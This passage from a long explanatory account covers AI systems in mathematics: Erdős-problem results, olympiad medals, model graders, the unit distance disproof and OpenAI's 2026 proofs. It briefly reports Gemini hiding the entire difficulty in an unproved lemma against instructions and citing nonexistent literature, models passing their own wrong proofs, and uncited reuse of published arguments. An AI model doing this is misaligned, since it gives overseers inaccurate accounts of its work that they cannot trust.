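The nine Erdős results come from seven numbered problems, since two count twice for separate parts. Two of the nine are variants of the main question, one of which Erdős never posed. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, quoted in Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus's *KI in der Mathematik* (2026), regards some of the results as real progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to answer. He describes others as partial, or as parallel to existing literature that nobody had recognised as a route to a proof. He considers the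 results much less significant than the proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic released later in the year.

Mathematicians have also used Nexus on problems outside the Erdős collection. Gergely Bérczi, who according to Aarhus University was the first research mathematician to work with it, helped choose problems, check solutions and write readable versions of the proofs. On a set of algebraic geometry problems, Nexus solved two of the four that were open. One had been open for about fifteen years, and a special case illustrates it. The monomials that divide at least one of x²y and yz² include one of degree 0, three of degree 1, four of degree 2 and two of degree 3. In the sequence 1, 3, 4, 2, the square of each middle number is at least the product of its neighbours. Nexus proved that this inequality holds for any two monomials of equal degree in three variables.

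Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested which parts of Nexus had mattered. AlphaProof alone, using tree search without training on variants, solved none of the nine Erdős problems. A basic system, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs and Lean returned error messages, solved all nine without AlphaProof or evolutionary search. Smaller Gemini models in the same loop solved none. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the simpler systems on two of the harder problems but about twice as expensive on most of the others. The team had chosen the nine because the full system had solved them, so the comparison could not reveal problems that only the basic system could solve. A later prover, *h1* (2026), solved five of six Erdős problems taken from the same study. Its attempts at the sixth, the one about digits, ran into Lean's time limits.

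Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars, excluding the money spent on the 344 problems that Nexus failed to solve. In many of those failures, Gemini put the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when it was instructed not to. In others, it relied on "established results" from the literature that did not exist. A tired reader might accept either argument, but Lean rejects both because the unproved step is still marked `sorry`.

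## The 2025 olympiad gold medals

AlphaProof relied on Lean to check every step of its 2024 olympiad proofs. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score with a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. During the contest, each model had to settle on one answer to each problem without a proof checker to verify its attempts.

### Two scores of 35

OpenAI's experimental model had the same time limit as the students, four and a half hours for each day's three problems, and worked from the official problem statements without tools or internet access. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, announced that it had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. OpenAI hired former olympiad medalists to grade the proofs, and three of them had to agree on each proof's score.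 OpenAI also posted the proofs online.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports the same score for Google's model, on the same five problems and within the same time limit. The olympiad's own coordinators marked the model's proofs by the criteria they used for students. The cutoff for gold was 35 points (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2025 results*, 2025), so either model would have dropped to silver if it had lost a single point.

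The coordinators certified Google's answers but not how Google had produced them. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the organisation could not check how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped the models, or whether the results could be reproduced.

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, two days before Google. The Express Tribune reported that the olympiad had asked companies in its official programme to wait until 28 July to announce theirs. OpenAI was not in that programme, and Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in Willison's post on Gemini's medal (2025), said a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. Demis Hassabis said Google had waited for the olympiad's permission to publish. Brown also said that the olympiad had invited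 OpenAI to a Lean version of the contest two months earlier, but OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language.

### What the companies disclosed about training

Until then, developers had mostly used reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. In one American contest, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A proof can run to several pages and take an expert hours to mark. Brown credited OpenAI's result to new general-purpose techniques for "hard-to-verify tasks". Sheryl Hsu, also on the team, told Scientific American in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that these included "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". This suggests that the training used some kind of grader, but the team did not describe one.

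The model spent hours on each set of problems and used parallel computing. In *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team could not give much detail about the methods.

Google disclosed a little more about the human help its model received. Luong and Lockhart write that the team trained Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. The team also gave it a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and general hints about olympiad questions. The finished model solved these five problems without a proof checker, but its training data might have included formal proofs, so the medal does not show what a model can learn without one.

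### Five accessible problems and one very hard one

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined the two medals using problem ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Chen's scale goes up to 50 for the hardest olympiad problems.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
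| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but no public model had solved it. Given n lines that together pass through every point of a triangular array with n points along each side, the task is to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side. The edge of the triangle contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If n is 4 or more, n such lines can't cover all the edge points, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle, and repeating the step reduces the problem to n = 3. Chen's solution covers this reduction in one sentence, while both models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that the models lack the spatial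 intuition that makes the step obvious to a person.

In Problem 3, f turns positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, and f(a) must divide b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such f and every n. Trying particular values of a and b shows that either f(n) always equals n or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, OpenAI's model argued roughly as follows. Suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Since f(r) = 1, setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because r divides rⁿ. So f(n) is always a power of 2, and a few more steps give c = 4.

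Chen helped mark this problem at the contest. Writing as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Chen recalled getting up at 5 a.m. to try it and having a full solution by 6. Chen usually feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 in four and a half hours.

Problem 6 was far harder. It asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2025×2025 grid while leaving exactly one empty square in every row and column. The obvious arrangement has the empty squares along the diagonal and a strip of tile on either side of each, which takes 4,048 tiles. The best possible number is 2,112. A 4×4 grid gives an idea of how to save tiles. The diagonal arrangement needs six, but this one needs only five (each letter is a tile, and the dots are empty squares):

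```
A · B B
A E E ·
· E E C
D D · C
```

A solver of Problem 6 also has to prove that no arrangement does better. Only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on it. OpenAI's model used a lot of computing power on the problem and returned "No answer". Wei and Hsu welcomed this because earlier models tended to produce a convincing but wrong solution.

Epoch AI concluded that the medals showed little about the models' abilities. Google had already reported in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved an American olympiad problem rated 30 for difficulty, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models had caught up with AlphaProof. Epoch AI was more impressed by the new models' reliability. Each could submit only one solution per problem, and neither left a logical gap in any of its five proofs.

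### Lean provers and public models

Two other systems worked on the same problems in Lean. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines a search for Lean proofs, a model that drafts an argument in ordinary language and breaks it into lemmas, and a separate geometry solver. It solved the same five problems as OpenAI's and Google's models. ByteDance reported that its Seed-Prover fully proved four problems in three days and earned 30 points with partial credit, a silver-medal score. It proved a fifth after the deadline. Both systems needed the problems written in Lean, while OpenAI's model and Gemini could start from the contest paper.

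MathArena, a project that tests models on newly published contest problems, had people grade proofs written by models that were already public. To produce each of its four submissions per problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, averaging about 13 points, below the 19 required for a bronze medal. In the best of its four attempts, it solved Problem 3 and earned significant partial credit on Problems 4 and 5.

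Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got much better results from the same model without training it further. In their pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a proof and tries to improve it. A second prompt has the model act as a strict examiner and list every error and gap. The model revises the proof, and the pipeline accepts it only after it has passed the examination five times. Huang and Yang reported correct solutions to the same five problems. In the first version of their work, people suggested induction for Problem 1 and coordinates for Problem 2 to the model. Epoch AI cautioned in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified the result.

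If the result is right, a public model could already write most of these proofs, but it needed repeated criticism to find and fix its mistakes. This is the same loop of proposer and verifier, except that the verifier is unreliable. A model that misses a certain kind of error when writing a proof may also miss it when checking one.

### What a gold medal measures

As in 2024, the problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. They may have learned standard techniques from older problems, as students do, but they had to combine these into complete arguments. Both models did far better than the average person who writes on the internet could, which counts against the lowest version of the imitation ceiling.

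The gold medals are not evidence for or against the strongest version of the claim, that models can produce results beyond human knowledge, because these problems, too, already had solutions. The contestants are also teenagers, five of whom scored full marks in 2025, and 26 of whom outscored the two models.

Wei said that olympiad problems take gifted students about an hour and a half each, while a research result may take a mathematician 1,500 hours. He thought the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, were "still very far away". The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison that same week, wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly in sight, but that some of the obstacles might soon fall. That proof came 16 months later. Both were right that an olympiad medal did not show that a model could do research, but the time people need to solve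 a problem was a poor guide to how soon a model would solve it.

### Full marks in 2026

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced scores of 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 contestants matched them, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the organisers marked the solutions.

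Other leading models also solved every problem outside the official contest. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models in which a complete proof earned seven points and a proof missing an essential step earned none. Another model audited each proof, and three former olympiad medalists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all the problems, while the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. The software around a model still made a big difference to its score. GLM 5.2, an open model, averaged 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn.

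Systems that write Lean proofs have also reached full marks. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that its system, built mainly on GPT-5.6, solved Lean versions of all six problems. The system also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, where AlphaProof had solved just over half of a smaller test portion. Olympiad and Putnam problems can no longer distinguish the strongest systems from one another.

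### Models as graders

NVIDIA's entry scored lower than these, but the company published its methods in detail. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a system that works entirely in ordinary language, using three versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra:

1. The three versions write 384 proofs of a problem, following eight prompts that suggest different approaches.
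2. Two of the versions judge each proof eight times. They give 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error.
3. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are 1. Otherwise, the models use the judges' criticisms to revise up to 16 of the best proofs, which yields 192 new attempts. This can continue for eight rounds.
4. All three versions mark the finalists from 0 to 7, and the system submits the proof with the highest average.

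Models also graded proofs during training. One version was trained by reinforcement learning, with a model judging its proofs. Another learned from 414,890 worked examples, more than half of which showed how to judge a proof rather than write one.

Such graders need strict instructions, because an incomplete proof can look convincing. The grading prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reserves 6 points for a nearly correct solution with small gaps. Substantial partial progress earns 1 point, and only if the official guidelines list it.

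NVIDIA's system officially scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own graders had estimated a total of about 32, as did a separate jury of models that marked the proofs after the contest. Both gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6.

The agreement between the two sets of model grades was misleading on the hardest problems, even though two points is a small error and the grades followed each other closely throughout the run. If a judge wrongly accepts a faulty proof one time in ten, 16 independent judges would almost never all accept it. But judges that miss the same kind of error could all accept it, and adding more of them would not help. Moshkov and colleagues suspect this happened here, because the separate jury made the same mistake as the system's own graders.

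## The Erdős problems: telling discovery from literature search

To test models on open problems instead of olympiad questions, researchers have often used the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them before he died in 1996. Checking whether a solution to one of these problems is new has often been harder than checking whether it is correct.

### What "open" means

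Erdős scattered his questions across more than a thousand papers and many letters, and offered prizes for some, from $10 to thousands of dollars. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the questions on a website in 2023 because it was hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. In August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

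"Open" on this site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. A solution may still exist in an old paper, perhaps one whose authors didn't know Erdős had asked the question.

In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about Erdős problem 339, and it pointed him to a paper that already contained the answer. According to Scientific American, Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to look for more. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems that they found solved in old papers, and ten more with partial progress.

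In October Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, presented these on social media as unsolved problems that GPT-5 had solved. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis taunted the company. The searches were useful because mathematicians had been wasting time on problems that others had already solved, but finding an existing proof is not evidence that a model can go beyond what people know.

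### Seven hundred problems, thirteen useful answers

Google DeepMind ran a more systematic test that December. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia writes solutions in ordinary language and judges them itself, so its check is a grader rather than a verifier. It passed 212 answers. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed these down to 27 for experts to examine closely. The final grades for the 212 answers were:

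| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 68.5% were wrong, even though Aletheia had already passed them.

The 50 answers in the second row are correct proofs of the wrong statements, many of them trivial. Some problems were missing a condition, either because someone had copied them incorrectly or because Erdős had left it out. More often, Aletheia did not know the site's conventions and chose another valid meaning of a technical term. In problem 75, about graphs that need infinitely many colours, the website had accurately copied a question that Erdős misstated in a 1995 paper. The team learned this from outside experts after confirming that Aletheia's solution was correct. A Lean proof of the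 same statement would have had the same fault.

The 13 remaining answers still had to be compared with the literature, which took longer than any other step. At one point the team thought nine of them were new. By the time it published, the number was five, and a week later it fell to four:

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to one part | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, but people had found one earlier | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
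| Solution that Aletheia found in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The answer to Problem 397 is easy to check. C(m) is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of such numbers equal, using different values of m throughout. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many. Its first case is C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), so dividing both sides by C(49) gives 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 6 × 924, and both sides are 5,544. GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Lean prover Aristotle later found the same formula. A 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team had included essentially the same question, which one person on a forum about the test had called "too easy", but someone noticed this only after all three systems had found the formula.

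### Resemblance to published work

A model can reproduce an argument from its training data without citing it, and perhaps without leaving any record that it has done so. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's working notes for signs that it had looked up the known solutions, but such a search cannot detect what the model learned in training.

Problem 1089 is a likely case. It asks how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answered this in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Aletheia's notes never mention that paper, but they repeatedly mention its sequel, which has an almost identical title.

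Aletheia probably rediscovered its construction for Problem 935 independently. After the study came out, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that the construction matched one van Doorn had posted on the site's page for another problem in November 2025. The post was too recent to be in the model's training data, and the logs showed that Aletheia had not opened the page. The team still moved the problem out of the "new" category because van Doorn had found the construction first.

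Human mathematicians rarely publish a result that turns out to be in print already. Feng and colleagues think AI solutions to Erdős problems often repeat published work because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention when people first found them. They think it highly plausible that people had also found the remaining "new" solutions and never bothered to publish them. In their view, none of these would make a research paper by itself, although problem 1051 led to one after people and AI systems generalised the solution.

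The study is unusually informative because it reports failures as well as successes. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions, so 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for new mathematics. That figure also doesn't reliably measure Aletheia's ability to solve open problems, because nobody knows how many of the 700 were misstated or already solved.

### Problem 728

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, also began trying AI models on the list in December 2025. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that the model had solved problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

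Their next candidate was problem 728, about factorials. The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!, with a gap of 2. The question is interesting only if a and b are limited, because otherwise the gap can be huge for trivial reasons.

Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, turned the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. The theorem says that the gap can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, even when a and b both stay close to n/2. The proof goes as follows:

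1. Set n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. The condition then says that the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides C(m). In the example, m = 5 and k = 2, and 21 divides 252.
2. Check this for one prime p at a time. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, p divides C(m) as many times as there are carries when you add m to itself in base p. In base 3, the number 5 is written 12, and 12 + 12 = 101 has two carries. So 3 divides 252 twice.
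3. Among m + 1, …, m + k, take the number that p divides the most times. The smaller number in step 1 contains p as a factor at most that many times. It is therefore enough to find an m that produces many carries, with none of the next k numbers divisible by an unusually high power of p.
4. For primes above 2k, the carries are always sufficient. For smaller primes, most values of m work, because many of their digits are large enough to cause a carry. Counting the exceptions for all these primes together shows that there are too few to rule out every m between M and 2M, once M is large.

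Barreto posted the first Lean proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in ordinary language, and Aristotle had turned it into Lean. But the website's wording of the problem was vague, and users agreed that the proof answered only one version of it. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version they thought Erdős had meant, and Aristotle produced a formal proof the next day.

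A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one. Tao called the result a milestone and "more or less autonomous", though the system had needed some feedback after its first attempt. Others had already proved similar results by similar methods.

Carl Pomerance, who had studied related divisibility questions in 2015, replied to the forum on 11 January that a similar theorem should follow from that earlier work, with the help of a lemma that also appears in the AI proof. He then wrote up the argument and proved a slightly stronger result. The solution to Problem 728 was therefore new as far as anyone could tell, but an expert could have found one by adapting a published method. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes 728 as a minor problem that was solved with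 known methods.

### Tao's list

Terence Tao set up a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Many of the early ones were literature searches. The categories separate the solutions that seem to be the AI's own from those with a close counterpart in print. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives these counts, from data up to 30 June 2026:

| Kind of contribution | Count |
|---|---|
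| AI alone | 57 |
| AI solution, with comparable work in the literature | 24 |
| AI building on the literature | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |

The wiki records varied activity rather than a tally of solved problems. Adding its figures could count a problem more than once, since the same problem may appear in several categories. Entries can also change category when someone finds an older paper.

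Some of the later contributions are more original. According to Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (May 2026), AI systems were still mostly reusing published techniques, but the solution to problem 1196 showed glimpses of original ideas. That problem concerns the possible size of sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Barreto and Price wrote the paper on it with Tao and other mathematicians.

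### The unit distance conjecture

The doubts about obscure problems did not apply to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős posed the question in 1946, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

A square grid of n points with spacing 1 gives almost 2n pairs at distance 1, because most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points. A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is 1/√5, most points have eight others at distance 1, one step away in one direction and two in the other, because 1² + 2² = 5. That makes almost 4n pairs. 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways, so with a spacing of 1/√325 most points in a large enough grid have 24 others at distance 1, which makes almost 12n pairs.

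Continuing this way, Erdős reached n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. The exponent is above 1 but falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above a fixed number greater than 1. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, report that most experts believed the conjecture was true. Noga Alon, who had often heard Erdős lecture on it, thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had worked on the problem at some point. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. A month before OpenAI's announcement, Bloom put the problem on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, in reply to people who had concluded from the AI solutions that all Erdős problems were trivial.

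### How the counterexample works

In Erdős's construction, each grid point is a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Dividing such a number by its mirror image, a − bi, gives a number of absolute value 1, such as (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. Adding this number to any point moves the point by exactly 1. To get many unit distances, you need a set in which many pairs of points differ by such numbers.

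OpenAI's model took its points from larger number systems called number fields, which mathematicians build by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the argument runs like this:

1. Choose a suitable field in which every number has f coordinates, each of them a complex number. The field's whole numbers, suitably scaled, form a regular lattice in the space of all f coordinates.
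2. Keep the lattice points whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of 0. Their number grows exponentially with f. Now drop all but one coordinate, which leaves a set of points in the plane.
3. Find lattice points whose coordinates all have absolute value exactly 1. These are the unit steps. They come from a prime such as 101, which splits in these fields into f mirror-image pairs of factors, much as 5 splits into 2 + i and 2 − i. The many ways to combine these factors give a number of steps that also grows exponentially with f.
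4. Let f increase. The points and the steps both grow exponentially, so the number of steps from a typical point is a fixed power of the number of points. The exponent therefore stays above 1.

This fails in most sequences of fields because the lattice becomes too sparse as f grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that there are infinite towers of fields where the lattice does not become too sparse, and the counterexample uses such a tower.

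The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This disproves the conjecture, but the extra factor of n^(6 × 10⁻³⁸) reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, soon raised the exponent in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) gives Sawin's exponent as 1.014114, still far below 4/3.

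### How people checked it, and what they found new

The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. Human readers checked the result. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved, to check it, and Litt was soon convinced. Litt and eight other mathematicians, including Alon, Bloom and Sawin, then published a simpler proof only a few pages long. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the short proof had made checking easier, since fewer people would have spent time on a long one.

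Most of the ingredients had already been published. Mathematicians had used towers of fields to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had published a similar way of combining prime factors. Alon and colleagues identify letting the size of the field grow without limit as a new ingredient. Sawin explains that this was hard to think of because, in any one field, the natural version of Erdős's construction gives the same bound as the ordinary grid, so there is no sign that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to build a counterexample from fields of limited size. Tsimerman had also thought of using fields of growing size, but that approach seemed daunting and often doesn't work.

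The nine mathematicians differ on how original this makes the proof. Arul Shankar sees evidence that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Timothy Gowers, who had helped mark AlphaProof's olympiad solutions, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. For this proof, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the fields grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be shorter than the list for the best human work on a related problem, but he would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

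Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group could have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. That may be true, but asking them to look for a counterexample would have given them Gowers's first hint, which the people who worked on the problem for 80 years did not have. Bloom points out that to succeed, a mathematician would have needed to doubt Erdős, persist with an unpromising construction and know the right part of number theory. The model's working notes show that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample.

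Wood also complains that the AI's paper does not cite closely related earlier work. When human authors leave out such work, colleagues assume they did not know of it, but a model has in some sense read nearly everything. Wang thinks the notes probably show the model using papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. As with problem 1089, it is hard to say how much the model drew on particular authors, but in this case nobody has found an earlier disproof of the conjecture itself.

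After the announcement, a team of agents described in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) found the central structure of OpenAI's solution over 15 rounds of exploration. The agents all ran Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Their developers already knew that the conjecture was false when they chose the problem, so this was an easier test than OpenAI's model had faced. The result still suggests that more than one model could find the idea.

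Four mathematicians, including Bloom, have since built on the idea, using related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. The conjecture predicted that adding or multiplying pairs of numbers from any large set must give a very large number of different sums or of different products. They found sets of real numbers with fewer of both than the conjecture allows. The version for whole numbers remains open.

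## OpenAI's proofs of 2026, from Navier–Stokes to the Unique Games Conjecture

In May 2026, nine mathematicians read OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and wrote a simpler version. Over the next five months, OpenAI released proofs faster than people could read them. It published ten results on August 1, a solution to a Millennium Prize problem on September 8, and hundreds of results on October 6. Lean verified some of these proofs before anyone understood them.

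### Ten results in August

An internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, produced the August results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers geometry, coding theory, quantum computing and other fields. The model disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes. It also settled a central question in group theory by proving that some infinite groups cannot be approximated by finite permutations.

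One of the ten results concerns Erdős problem 183. If every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of k colours, a large enough set must contain a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. The minimum number of points that guarantees this is 6 for two colours and 17 for three. The problem is to determine how fast this number grows with k, and the model proved that it grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power k.

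People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices. Willison (2026) reported the figure as less than $2,000 per problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

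### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous material instead of a collection of molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

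The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one solves the problem. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force on it always flows smoothly. Versions C and D state that some flow breaks down when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's system proved C and D, so its proof leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid in the proof starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up. The speed grows without limit in a finite time, but the energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. A ball of fluid half as wide contains an eighth as much fluid, so it can move twice as fast with half the kinetic energy.

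The hard part is keeping the outside force smooth, since an infinite force could easily produce an infinite speed. In the proof, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) all become enormous but almost cancel. The remainder is the outside force, which stays smooth even as the speed becomes infinite.

OpenAI's researchers started the project on September 1 after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave different versions of each open problem to different groups of AI agents, all running a new internal model. They also gave the agents some easier problems, such as whether a fluid with no viscosity can break down without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours.

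The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution for fluids without viscosity. They used OpenAI's Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

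The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

The rumour came from the work of Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had found a breakdown in a fluid with no viscosity but with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they got that result first. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning that the pair were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the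 pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

The system therefore had more human help than the phrase "autonomous agents" suggests. The rumour gave the researchers reason to think such problems could now be solved, and they chose which earlier result to build on and which ideas to share. But by OpenAI's account, the agents found the mathematical argument themselves.

### How many results came out in October

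OpenAI announced on September 21, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the same model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. By the October release, it had solved many more.

The public repository contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families, covering 17 fields. Reports of the release give different totals because some count manuscripts and others count families. The number of families is the better guide to the number of separate advances, since a family can contain several manuscripts on related results. The Unique Games Conjecture family, for example, has separate papers on the conjecture itself and on problems it was expected to settle.

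One family of results proves a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros of the zeta function in part of the region where the full hypothesis forbids them. Another proves that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. A third proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. The release also included the upper bound of 9/4 for the exponent of matrix multiplication.

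Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any transformation if given access to a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. The model proved that a quantum computer can do this, although most researchers had expected that it could not.

Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%, but this is a rough estimate because one family may answer several problems.

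When OpenAI released the manuscripts, Lean had checked the main result of 162 of them, or 22%. OpenAI has since added formal proofs, and a later count on the Xena blog found at least some Lean code for about 45%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a manuscript can have some Lean code without a formal proof of its main result. The *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

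### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to disclose

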